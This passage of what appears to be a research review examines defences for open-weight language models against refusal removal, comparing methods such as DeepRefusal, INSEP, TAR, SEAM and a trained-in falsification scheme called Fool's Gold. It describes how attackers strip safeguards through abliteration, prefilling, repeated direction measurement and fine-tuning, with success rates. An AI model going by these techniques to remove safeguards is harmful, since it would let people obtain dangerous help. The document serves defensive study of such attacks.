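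They also trained models on the same data without simulating removal. The attack then succeeded 51% of the time on Llama, 70% on Mistral and 44% on Gemma, so additional refusal training helps some models a lot and others hardly at all. Abu Shairah and colleagues compared their extended-refusal models with versions that had received no additional training, so some of the improvement they found may come from the thousands of extra refusals, though it is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

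*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the simulated removal less predictable. Its method, DeepRefusal, measures the refusal direction once before training, then suppresses it at random layers and tokens during training. In the preferred setting, it selects each layer, and each token within a selected layer, with probability 0.5. On average, a quarter of the layer-and-token combinations therefore lose the direction at each step, and the model has to recover the decision to refuse at the others. In some training examples, the reply already contains the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model learns to break off and refuse. Training takes about 45 minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

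DeepRefusal cut the success rate of an attacker who measured a new refusal direction on the defended model from 92.5% to 0.2% on Llama 3 8B. The rate fell from 79% to 0% on Gemma 7B, but only from 90% to 37% on Llama 2 7B. The defense also lowered Llama 3's score for conversation quality from 6.9 to 5.9 out of 10.

The two groups disagree about whether to keep the direction fixed during training. Xie and colleagues found that when they recomputed it as the model changed, the recomputed directions were unstable and the attack succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3. Yu and colleagues also recomputed it and reported good results. Other researchers' results with ReFAT have varied widely. Muhamed and colleagues found that ReFAT did well against standard abliteration. Brugere and colleagues found that their reimplementation did worse on average than no defence.

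### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

Brugere and colleagues argue that training a model to withstand the removal of one estimated direction leaves harmful and harmless requests easy to tell apart. An attacker can then measure again and find another usable direction. Their method, INSEP, is designed to shrink the difference the attacker measures.

INSEP takes a reading from each prompt, which is the amount of the refusal direction in its activation. It then calculates

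separability = (mean harmful reading − mean harmless reading)² / (variance of harmful readings + variance of harmless readings)

If the means differ by 4 and each group has a variance of 1, the separability is 4² / (1 + 1) = 8. If training narrows the gap to 1 and raises each variance to 2, the separability falls to 1² / (2 + 2) = 0.25. When the readings follow bell curves, a random harmful request has a higher reading than a random harmless one 99.8% of the time in the first case and 69% in the second. A model can't lower its separability by shrinking all its activations equally, because the numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor.

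Each training step starts with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. INSEP finds the axis along which the harmful prompts lie farthest from the harmless ones relative to their spread, then selects the 64 of each kind that this axis separates best. This focuses training on the differences that remain largest as the model changes.

INSEP then reduces the separability of the selected prompts at the layer where it is highest. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of additional weights. It measures the refusal direction again at each step, as an attacker would on the finished model. The full objective is

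4 × (separability / starting separability) + 4 × (refusal loss) + 2 × (compliance loss) + 2 × (prefill loss)

The refusal loss keeps the model's responses to harmful requests close to the original model's refusals, and the compliance loss keeps its responses to harmless requests close to the original model's answers. The prefill loss trains the model to refuse even when its reply already begins with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". Training takes 150 steps.

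The losses that preserve behaviour are necessary because a developer could otherwise make harmful and harmless requests inseparable by destroying the model's ability to distinguish them. Methods for linear concept erasure do something close to this by changing activations so that no linear classifier can detect a chosen concept. Brugere and colleagues point out that erasing the concept behind refusal would erase refusal as well. A model that cannot distinguish a request for a bomb from a request for a cake has no basis for refusing only the first. Abliteration is itself a crude erasure along one direction, so a developer who used this defence would remove refusal just as the attacker would.

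Brugere and colleagues tested the parts of the objective on Qwen2.5-7B, using a classifier that scores harmful compliance from 0 to 1. After standard abliteration, the undefended model scored 0.80 and the model with the full method scored 0.05. Without the separability term, the score was 0.38, so the other losses alone provide some protection, but much less. Without the compliance loss, the score was 0.03, but only 59% of replies were coherent, so the harm score alone would make this model look better than the one with the full method.

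The full method barely changed the model's coherence or its MMLU score. It increased over-refusal more in some models than in others. The share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model did not refuse fell from 90% to 78% on Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, but by only about one percentage point on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Whether refusal has moved or become entangled

A model that still refuses after losing its measured refusal direction must base refusal on something else, which could be structure it needs for other purposes or another direction that a better search would find. Xie and colleagues provide some evidence on this by attacking the same defended models in two ways. One attack removes the direction measured on the original model, and the other a direction measured on the defended model. The table gives attack success rates, including those for Circuit Breakers, the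 defence that scrambles activations on harmful requests.

| Model and defence | Direction from the original model | Direction from the defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers | 48.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, DeepRefusal | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, Circuit Breakers | 7.9% | 66.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, DeepRefusal | 0.0% | 36.9% |
| Gemma 7B, Circuit Breakers | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Gemma 7B, DeepRefusal | 1.3% | 0.0% |

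On Llama 2, DeepRefusal made the original direction useless to the attacker, but one measured on the defended model worked more than a third of the time, so refusal had at least partly moved. With Circuit Breakers on Llama 3, the original direction still worked about half the time, but one measured on the defended model was no longer useful. This looks like concealment, which an attacker could get around by measuring the direction on an undefended checkpoint. On Llama 3 and Gemma, DeepRefusal resisted attacks using either direction. These last results fit entanglement best, but they would look the same if refusal had moved somewhere that an average difference does not reveal.

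The strength of the training also matters. When Xie and colleagues lowered DeepRefusal's suppression probability to 0.3 on Llama 3, attacks using the original direction succeeded 11% of the time and attacks using a newly measured one succeeded 74% of the time. In this series of tests, attacks using the newly measured direction succeeded only 3% of the time at 0.5 and never at 0.7. Mild training seems to shift refusal to a new direction, while stronger training stops the standard method from finding a usable one. But stronger training also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused in a test of over-refusal, from 23.5% at 0.3 to 28.5% at 0.5 and 40.5% at 0.7.

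None of these figures shows how much removing refusal damages the model. Direct evidence of entanglement would be an attack that removes refusal and ruins the model in the process. The nearest example comes from tests by Muhamed and colleagues, where repeated measurement never gave the attacker a usable copy of the ReFAT model. However, an automated search for weight edits defeated ReFAT in the same study. Heretic, the search tool that Brugere and colleagues used in their own tests, favours edits that leave a model's ordinary output nearly unchanged. If the edits found against ReFAT were of this kind, refusal can be removed with little damage to the model, and the damage under repeated measurement came from a crude attack method.

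INSEP's results give some support to entanglement. In Llama-3.2-1B, readings along the refusal direction ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 99.7% of the time before training and 49% afterwards, which is about chance. The information was still there, because a direction that also accounts for the variation within the harmful and harmless groups ranked the prompts correctly 99.9% of the time. This also matters to anyone who monitors activations.

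Refusal could have moved to that second direction, so Brugere and colleagues removed it as well. On the undefended model this raised the harm score from 0.08 to 0.40. On the defended model the score was only 0.04, about the same as after standard abliteration, so refusal had not moved there. They argue that the direction reflects the content of a prompt more than the decision to refuse, because it separates harmful from harmless prompts even in the original model's first layer. An attack that removes a whole set of local directions did only a little better, averaging a harm score of 0.11 across eight defended models, compared with 0.42 without the defence.

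INSEP's protection is weaker at prompt positions that its training did not cover. The standard version reduces separability only at the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3.2-1B, attackers who measured at that token achieved a harm score of 0.04, while those who measured one token earlier achieved 0.13. When attackers could search the last five tokens and choose the best layer, the worst-case score was 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Training on all five positions reduced the worst-case score to 0.13 but took 500 steps. If refusal were thoroughly entangled with the rest of the model, the attacker's choice of token should matter less.

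Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who re-optimise their direction on the defended model. Such an attacker searches for whatever direction controls refusal, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on undefended models, so reducing the difference between the averages may not hinder the search. They also did not test the repeated measurement that gradually weakened the decoy defence, and their largest models had 14 billion parameters. They describe INSEP as making attacks that estimate a direction more difficult, and do not claim that it would stop every attacker.

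INSEP gave almost no protection against harmful fine-tuning in its developers' own experiment. After 100 training steps, Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without it. INSEP entangles refusal to make it hard to delete, but an attacker can fine-tune a model to comply without first locating refusal. DeepRefusal's developers excluded fine-tuning from their study, and Abu Shairah and colleagues tested only abliteration.

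## The case that an attacker who holds the weights will win

Sceptics expect any safeguard that consists only of weights to fail, as INSEP did against fine-tuning, because an attacker can choose a method the developer didn't prepare for. They point to the attacker's structural advantages and to published defences that failed when other researchers tested them. They don't all think the problem is hopeless. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) report two such failures in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, but allow that developers may still improve the defences.

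### The attacker's advantages

The sceptics' argument has four premises. The first is that developers cannot repair weights they have released. People who have downloaded a model keep the flawed copy, and those who want to misuse it have no reason to switch to a better-protected one. A defence therefore has to withstand every attack invented for as long as the model remains useful.

The attacker also moves second and works in private. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, build this order into their definition of tamper resistance. The developer releases a model θ, the attacker alters it, and the safeguard counts as tamper-resistant only if the altered model remains safe across a broad range of strong attacks. In the worst case,

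safety under attack = the lowest safety of attack(θ) over all attacks the attacker can afford

The lowest value matters because an attacker working offline can try many attacks unobserved and keep the one that succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A defence that stops 80% of attempts would have a 67% chance of failing within five attempts and a 99% chance within twenty.

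The third premise is that one successful attack can serve everyone, because people who download the altered copy of the model need neither the skill nor the computing power that the attack required.

Finally, the dangerous ability remains in the model, because refusal training only teaches it to withhold what it knows. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, argue that malicious fine-tuning often removes refusal without adding any new ability. The attacker therefore needs only one way to remove the refusal. This argument would not apply to a model whose developer had kept the dangerous material out of its training data.

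Most of this argument also applies to stolen weights. The developer can't update the thief's copy or watch what the thief does with it, and the model still has its dangerous abilities. The third premise is less certain, because a government or criminal group may prefer to keep a stolen model to itself. A thief may also know less about the defence than someone attacking a published method.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the undefended checkpoint

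Muhamed and colleagues applied Kerckhoffs's principle when they assumed that attackers would know about DDO. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The key is a small piece of information that the cipher's users can store separately and replace if it leaks.

AMRA's random aliases and DDO's trained decoys work somewhat like keys. They differ from model to model, so reading the paper doesn't reveal them. But the model needs them to run, so the developer has to release them with the weights and can't replace them afterwards. The protection lasts only until attackers find or get around them, which took 20 minutes or less for DDO using repeated measurement.

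An attacker who also has an older, undefended checkpoint avoids even that delay. They can use the older copy, or compare the two sets of weights to see what the developer changed. For the version of DDO that alters nine neurons in Llama-3-8B, the comparison would reveal all nine. A refusal direction measured on the older copy may also work on the new one, as it did about half the time against Circuit Breakers on Llama 3.

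The problem extends beyond near-identical copies to base models. Developers often publish a base model, from before most of the refusal training, alongside the chat version. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested public base versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral models. A base model follows instructions less well, but it has much of the same knowledge and less refusal to remove. A developer who wants to hide refusal should therefore withhold the base model as well. Comparing the two models helps an attacker less when refusal is entangled, because finding it doesn't make it easy to remove, but the attacker can still use the unprotected copy.

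### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to overcome the attacker's second move by simulating it. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), begins with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or a technique that suppresses knowledge about weapons. It then repeatedly fine-tunes temporary copies of the model as an attacker might, measures how well the safeguard survives, and adjusts the original so that later copies will resist better. The training minimises

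λ₁ × (average tamper-resistance loss after simulated attacks) + λ₂ × (loss on harmless text + change in activations on harmless text)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resisting attacks and preserving useful abilities. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects a copy after many training steps would be very expensive. TAR uses an approximation, in which it works out the correction for the attacked copy and applies it to the original.

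The choice of tamper-resistance loss was crucial. An earlier approach rewarded the model for making the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible. These models produced huge errors during the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. To suppress weapons knowledge, TAR instead rewards the attacked copy for keeping its next-token predictions uncertain. In training, this eventually obstructed the simulated attacker at every step.

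Tamirisa and colleagues report that their safeguards withstand hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in tests with up to 26 attacks. According to Qi and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps.

### How small changes reversed published claims

Qi and colleagues first posted their re-examination of two defences, TAR and RepNoise, in December 2024. RepNoise trains a model to turn its activations on harmful material into near-random noise. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

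Qi and colleagues first repeated the original tests. For RepNoise, they used the published model, code and settings, but shuffled the training examples differently in each run. In two of the three settings, the most successful of five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as the undefended one after the same attack. The developers' reported result was real, but it came from a single ordering of the data.

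Qi and colleagues tested the version of TAR that suppresses knowledge of biological weapons, since its developers had claimed only marginal gains for the refusal version. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions where guessing scores 25%. The original paper reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the accuracy of the original Llama 3 model.

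They also found that some attacks on TAR had failed because the defence made the first few training steps so unstable that they damaged the model. An attack designed to keep those steps stable succeeded consistently. Tamirisa and colleagues had criticised earlier methods for obstructing only the start of an attack, but their own method seems to have kept part of that weakness.

Some of the apparent protection came from how the developers tested their models. An early TAR model scored at chance when the test counted only the first token it produced as its answer. When the researchers asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full replies, accuracy rose above 45% without any attack. A later version corrected this but also became overcautious about harmless biology.

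The most important results for the sceptics' fourth premise came from fine-tuning on harmless data. Training on a hundred harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model recovered much of its suppressed knowledge after training on the data its developers had used to preserve its other abilities. Qi and colleagues argue that neither model had lost the information, because harmless data could not have put it back.

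They also object to reporting an average over many attacks. Of the 28 attacks in the original TAR evaluation, 20 were variations of one approach on one dataset. Only two used low-rank fine-tuning, which takes little compute. TAR's own developers had found that it largely broke the defence. If two attacks out of 28 succeed completely and the rest fail, the average success rate is 7%, but an attacker who can try them all will succeed every time.

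### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built a shared test to replace each research group's own choice of attacks and measures. They cite a review which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find the best defences withstand only several hundred.

TamperBench covers nine attacks and 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences: TAR, ReFAT, Circuit Breakers, Triplet and LAT. Triplet extends Circuit Breakers by training the model to keep harmful and harmless activations apart, and LAT trains the model while disturbing its activations. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth alters the model's internal representations while it runs. The benchmark does not include abliteration.

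For each pair of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 configurations. The researchers kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether a reply complies and how specific and convincing it is.

Every model had a worst-case score above 0.68. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.88 at worst and averaged 0.77 across the malicious attacks. The most effective attacks usually mixed a small share of harmful examples in with harmless ones.

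Triplet did best among the defences that preserved the model's abilities. It lowered the average score by 0.25 but the worst-case score by only 0.01, so it would hinder someone who tried one attack and do almost nothing against someone who tried all nine. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.21, but the model it defended scored only about 16% on the ability test before any attack, compared with 44% for the undefended model. The exact size of TAR's gain is uncertain, because a reduction of 0.21 implies a worst-case score of 0.67, yet the paper also reports that every model above a billion parameters scored more than 0.77.

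Removing ReFAT's refusal carelessly can ruin the model's useful abilities, but a more careful search can avoid the damage. When the researchers searched only for harmfulness, with no limit on lost ability, full fine-tuning reduced ReFAT's accuracy from 40% to zero. With the limit in place, at least one attack still produced a highly harmful model that kept most of its abilities. The limit is imprecise because the ability test used only 140 questions, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points at 44% accuracy.

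### Known attacks that need no training

TAR and many similar defences assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues tested such defences against two attacks that don't involve fine-tuning, abliteration and prefilling. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply so that the model appears to have already agreed. Both attacks were already publicly known.

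They trained versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with TAR and with SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model. Training changes weights in the direction that reduces errors most quickly, which mathematicians call the negative gradient. SEAM makes the gradients for harmful and harmless text point in opposite directions by minimising

cosine similarity (gradient on harmful text, gradient on harmless text)

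At a value of −1, each step that improves harmful answers makes harmless ones worse. Abliteration doesn't follow either gradient, so this trap doesn't directly affect it.

Across the main tests, attack success rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. One exception to the low starting point was TAR on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, where the model already gave harmful answers 29% of the time. The upper figures also depend on a generous definition of success, because the researchers made up to 96 differently edited copies of each model and counted a request as answered if any copy answered it. The table lists this rate separately from the success rate of a single edit chosen beforehand using other requests. All figures are for Llama-3.1-8B, and the first column names the set of requests.

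| Requests | Defence | No attack | One chosen edit | Any of 96 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 84% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 30% | 62% or 68% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 8% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 40% | 33% or 77% |

For both AdvBench and HarmBench, the paper gives two different values for TAR in the last column, and the two HarmBench values are far apart. Counting a request as a success if any of its 96 replies succeeds also magnifies the judge model's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies and its errors were independent, 62% of requests would get at least one false alarm. The errors are unlikely to be independent, so the real inflation should be smaller, but the single-edit results are still a better guide to how one altered model would perform if someone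 published it.

On that measure, the case against SEAM is strong. A single edit defeated it on two of the three sets, and ten edits reached 93% on the third. The case against TAR is weaker, since one edit barely changed its result on BeaverTails. But even before any attack, TAR reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, from 68% to 47%, while SEAM reduced it only to 63%.

Prefilling alone had little effect on the 8-billion-parameter models but helped more on smaller ones. Against SEAM on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, abliteration alone succeeded 41% of the time, and abliteration combined with prefilling succeeded 80% of the time. A defence tested against each attack separately may therefore look stronger than it is.

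Kuo and colleagues also noticed that harmful and harmless requests were more clearly separated in TAR's activations than in SEAM's, and they suggest that a strong safeguard depends on telling the two apart. Brugere and colleagues built INSEP on nearly the opposite idea, that attackers benefit when the two are easy to separate. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because INSEP reduces the separation at the end of the prompt, where attackers usually measure it, while Kuo and colleagues compared activations after the model had written 128 tokens of its reply. A model's activations could separate the two poorly at the first point and still separate them clearly at the second.

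### Abliteration-resistant tuning

Kuo and colleagues propose a partial remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). During training, ART estimates a refusal direction at every layer, finds the layer where removing that direction most increases the likelihood of harmful answers, and removes it there in a temporary copy of the model. It then adjusts the original model so that the edited copy becomes worse at producing harmful answers. ReFAT and DeepRefusal also simulate removal, but they train the model to refuse without the direction, whereas ART only makes the harmful answer less likely.

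On a Gemma model with a billion parameters, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. It reduced the rate from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. With ART alone, the model refused 11% of harmless instructions, up from none. But adding ART to TAR lowered such refusals from 13.5% to 5%.

A second experiment compared fine-tuning and abliteration on Llama-3.1-8B.

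| Version of the model | Success of fine-tuning | Success of abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM with ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART gives no protection against fine-tuning, and even the best combination fails against abliteration two times in three. The results also depend heavily on the evaluation. Abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time here but only 26% in the earlier test on BeaverTails, which used a different judge. Kuo and colleagues kept ART's training short and present it as a first attempt, so longer training might do better. They still conclude that robust protection will probably require removing harmful knowledge, not just refusing to reveal it.

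### The defenders' replies

Muhamed and colleagues reply, in the case of DDO, that most attackers rely on ready-made tools. This reply is weak for defences that resist only fine-tuning, because abliteration is a ready-made method that works on many of them. The value of a defence that does break current tools depends on how soon someone publishes a better tool or an unlocked copy. Tests on research models can't measure that delay. Measuring it would require a popular model released with a defence and without any public undefended checkpoint. Researchers could then record when altered copies appeared, check whether they worked and count how many people downloaded them.

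Another reply is that raising the cost and skill an attack requires is worthwhile even if experts still succeed. Qi and colleagues compare this with the rating of safes. One certificate states that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, which buyers find useful even though nobody thinks the safe is unbreakable. Tamirisa and colleagues put an upper limit on how expensive an attack needs to be, because an attacker who could afford a large fraction of a model's original training could train an unprotected model instead.

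The increases measured so far are far below that limit. Five repetitions of an attack were enough against RepNoise and TAR in tests by Qi and colleagues. Against SEAM, ten edits recovered most of the success of the full search. Sharing also divides the cost, so a $5,000 attack whose result is used by 10,000 people works out at 50 cents each. The reply is stronger against a thief who keeps the model private and pays the whole cost. To support it, developers would need to show how attack success grows with money, time and expertise, using the best known attacks and counting only models that still give accurate answers. Trials with people of different skill levels would be more informative than automated searches run by specialists.

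Defenders also argue that a breakable safeguard can still be useful as one layer among several. The results for ART give this some support. An attacker who chose the better of the two attacks would succeed 83% of the time against TAR, 77% against ART and 67% against both together. But adding a layer can also make an attack more successful. Abliteration succeeded 65% of the time against ART alone and 78% when SEAM was added. Layers also multiply an attacker's difficulty only if breaking one doesn't help with the next, and someone with the weights can remove them one at a time and check the result after each. The tests didn't include an attacker who fine-tunes and abliterates the same model. For closed models, the other layers include the security that keeps the weights from being stolen, so hardened refusal would matter only after that security had failed.

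A defence may be worth having even if it never stops a determined attacker. People who fine-tune a model for an ordinary purpose can accidentally weaken its refusals, and in TamperBench harmless fine-tuning tended to make models more harmful. Qi and colleagues count resistance to such accidents as progress, provided that developers don't present it as security against misuse. To show that a defence provides this resistance, developers would only need to run ordinary fine-tuning on a wide range of harmless data and measure the model's harmfulness before and after.

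## The case for letting refusal be removed and falsifying the answers

The sceptics argue that dangerous knowledge stays in the model, so an attacker needs only one way to remove refusal. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft Azure, accepts this. His training method, Fool's Gold, leaves the model open to abliteration. Once someone removes its refusal, the trained model answers harmful requests fluently but often gets a critical detail wrong, with no sign of which answers are wrong.

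The method can work without making every answer wrong, because someone who follows a faulty procedure for a chemical or biological weapon spends time, money and materials before finding out that it fails. If half of a model's answers are wrong and the user can't tell which half, the user has to check every critical detail, and a person who can do that needs the model less. The argument is weaker where answers are easy to test. For example, someone who asks for malicious code can run it.

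### Deception in computer security

Russinovich draws on a tradition called defensive deception, in which defenders who can't keep intruders out try to control what the intruders learn. He traces it to Clifford Stoll, who planted fabricated documents for an intruder and described the pursuit in a 1989 book. Later defenders built honeypots, which are fake systems that attract intruders, and placed decoy documents among real files. In 2013, Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest proposed honeywords, false passwords that a system stores beside each real one so that a thief who steals the list doesn't know which will work.

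Such deception must use false material that the attacker cannot tell from real material, and it must keep working after the attacker learns about the method. Honeywords meet the second requirement because a thief who knows about them still has to guess which password is real.

A login with a honeyword also warns the system's owner of the theft. Fool's Gold gives no such warning, because released weights send nothing back to the developer. The deception has to be in the weights, since an attacker could discard any separate program that supplied false answers.

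### Training two behaviours into one set of weights

The developer first abliterates the original model and collects its answers to harmful requests that it consistently refused before abliteration. The abliterated model then rewrites each answer, changing one critical detail but keeping the topic, tone, format and length. Automated checks reject rewrites that contain warnings, hedges or other signs of falsification. Because the model writes the false answers itself, they stay close to what it would normally produce.

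Training then simulates abliteration, as ReFAT does, but rewards the model for giving the decoy answer instead of refusing. The first stage of training minimises

(decoy loss with refusal removed) + (refusal loss in the normal state) + 2 × (change in output on harmless requests in the normal state)

The decoy loss falls as the false answers become more likely under simulated attack. The other two terms preserve the released model's original refusals and penalise changes to its harmless answers. This stage takes 300 steps, and the developer remeasures the refusal direction every 100 steps as the model changes.

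After the first stage, the model still gives many correct answers under attack, because it has kept the knowledge and can express it in new words. The developer therefore attacks the current version, draws 16 answers to each training request, and has a judge model sort them into flawed and usable ones. Preference training then makes the flawed answers more likely relative to the usable ones. For each pair of answers to the same request, it minimises

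−log σ(0.1 × [log(F / F₀) − log(U / U₀)])

F is the probability that the model under simulated attack gives the flawed answer, and U is the probability that it gives the usable one. F₀ and U₀ are the same probabilities in a fixed reference copy, and σ again rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At the start, F = F₀ and U = U₀, so the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles F and halves U, the loss falls to about 0.63. The two normal-state penalties remain active throughout.

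The developer can repeat this for up to eight rounds, then releases the version that gives the most flawed answers under attack without declining too many harmless requests in normal use. Both stages are necessary. When Russinovich used preference training alone, only 4.7% of the attacked model's answers had a fatal flaw.

### A test with a harmless marker

Russinovich tested whether simulating the attack causes the behaviour to appear only after an attack. He replaced the false answers with a harmless fixed phrase and trained Qwen3-14B to begin its replies to certain prompts with it. One version learned the phrase under simulated abliteration and the other in the normal state, with the same penalties for changes to refusal and harmless behaviour. He trained each version three times and tested every copy on 101 new prompts, before and after a separately derived attack.

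| Training | Probability of the marker before attack | Probability of the marker after attack |
|---|---|---|
| With simulated attack | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| Ordinary | 78.31% | 0.14% |

The figures are average probabilities that a reply opens with the marker. Abliteration almost eliminated the marker after ordinary training but switched it on after training with simulated attack. In the second case, an attacker triggers the marker by removing the refusal direction.

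The comparison is convincing for the marker because the two versions differed only in the state they were in when they learned it. But a fixed phrase is much easier to learn than a plausible error in a technical answer, and the test used only one model. Evidence that the method can also falsify answers has to come from the main experiments.

### Results on eight models

Russinovich applied the method to eight models from five families, then attacked each finished model from scratch. GPT-4.1 judged the answers by checking three to seven critical details in each. It recorded a fatal flaw if the procedure would fail as written for reasons a layperson wouldn't recognise. The table gives the share of answers with such a flaw for requests the developer hadn't used for training. The last column shows how much more the defended model declined harmless requests before any attack, on a scale from 0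 to 1.

| Model | Flawed answers after attack, undefended | Flawed answers after attack, defended | Increase in declining harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14% | 20% | 0.066 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% | 0.092 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 7% | 65% | 0.085 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% | 0.031 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% | 0.006 |
| gemma-4-31B | 2% | 86% | 0.016 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6% | 62% | 0.015 |
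| Qwen3.8-27B | 10% | 51% | 0.085 |

Seven models met the criteria that Russinovich had set in advance, which included flaws in at least 40% of answers. Their flaw rates ranged from 51% to 90%, which was 27 to 84 percentage points higher than when the same models were attacked without the defense. Qwen3.5-9B failed, with an increase of less than seven points. Much of the 73% flaw rate for gpt-oss-20b was not due to the defense, because nearly half of the undefended model's answers already had a fatal flaw. On 100 requests set aside for confirmation, that model's flaw rate rose by only 13.5 points.

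Repeated sampling recovers fully correct content on 8.3% of test requests for Qwen3-14B, the best-protected model, and on 62.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, although each figure comes from only 24 requests. The percentage of single answers that contain flaws can therefore greatly overstate the protection against someone who asks many times.

The defense mostly had little effect on normal use. Refusal of harmful requests stayed within two percentage points of the original rate, and accuracy on school mathematics fell by no more than one point. Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.8-27B met the limit of 0.10 for declining harmless requests, but the margin of error for both extends beyond it. Before any attack, the defended gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong answers to questions about ordinary laboratory protocols about five percentage points more often than the original. Russinovich acknowledges that the falsification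 on that model isn't fully confined to hazardous requests. Training the defense into gemma-4-31B took about 30 hours.

### Attackers who can't see the errors

An attacker usually checks whether a model complies and whether its answers look good, and Fool's Gold barely changes either. On harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test that scores the apparent quality of answers, the attacked Qwen3-14B scored 0.74 with the defence and 0.79 without it. Among answers that scored at least 0.5, the judge found fatal flaws in 98% of them with the defence and 38% without it.

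This also affects attackers who retrain the model. Russinovich used reinforcement learning to reward the defended Qwen3-14B for compliance, without checking whether its answers were correct. Refusal largely disappeared, but 53 to 65% of the answers had fatal flaws, compared with 7 to 8% when he trained the undefended model the same way. The more compute-intensive version of this attack earned a higher reward on the defended model than on the undefended one, so an attacker watching the reward would think the attack had succeeded.

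Fine-tuning on harmless data gave a more mixed result. It reduced the rate of fatal flaws in the attacked Qwen3-14B's answers from 83% to 42%, and the rate was still falling when the experiment ended. But the share of critical details the model stated correctly stayed at about 16%, compared with 52% for the undefended model. The answers had become vaguer, so they contained fewer definite errors but no additional useful information.

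Some tests can detect the errors. A classifier trained on answers labelled as flawed or sound ranked a flawed answer as more likely to be flawed than a sound one 93% of the time from the text alone. One that read the model's activations did so 97% of the time. Russinovich replies that an attacker would need reliable labels to train such a classifier, and that discarding wrong answers doesn't supply the right ones. A differently designed test of text classifiers in the same paper gave only 56%, close to chance, so it remains unclear how easily the errors can be detected.

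### How far to trust the judge

All the main results depend on a language model's judgement of technical procedures. Russinovich asked a specialist in chemical, biological and related hazards to reassess 140 answers without seeing the model's verdicts. The specialist reached a decision on 101 of them. They agreed with 86% of the model's verdicts that an answer was fatally flawed, but found fatal flaws in 40% of the answers the model had passed.

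These error rates allow a rough correction:

estimated share flawed = 0.86 × (share judged flawed) + 0.40 × (share judged sound)

For Qwen3-14B, the correction lowers the defended rate from 90% to about 81% and raises the undefended rate from 19% to about 49%, so the gain shrinks from 71 points to about 32. Russinovich likewise estimates that the expert's verdicts roughly halve the gains but leave them positive on the models the audit covered.

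The correction assumes that the judge errs equally often on defended and undefended answers. In the audit, it missed 17 of the 22 flaws that the expert found in undefended answers but only 6 of the 39 in defended ones, so the real gain may be smaller still. A paired comparison on Qwen3-14B still favoured the defence. In 22 of the 28 pairs where the expert found a fatal flaw in only one answer, that answer came from the defended model. An analysis restricted to first-seen examples was not statistically significant. A second judge, GPT-5.5, confirmed 92% of the first judge's fatal verdicts, but both judges come from the same company and may make the same mistakes.

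The evidence supports a real effect, but its size is uncertain. It also suggests that undefended models are less reliable after an attack than compliance scores imply, so Fool's Gold can add less protection.

### Ways around the falsification

Fool's Gold does nothing against an attacker who gets past refusal with prompts instead of editing the weights. When Russinovich used such prompts on the defended Qwen3-14B, the model refused less than 2% of the time. About 19% of its answers had fatal flaws, much the same as for the original model. He presents this limit as necessary, because decoys that appeared in the model's normal state would also affect ordinary users. But someone who holds the weights can also send prompts, so the defence helps only if the model resists them well enough that attackers have to change its weights.

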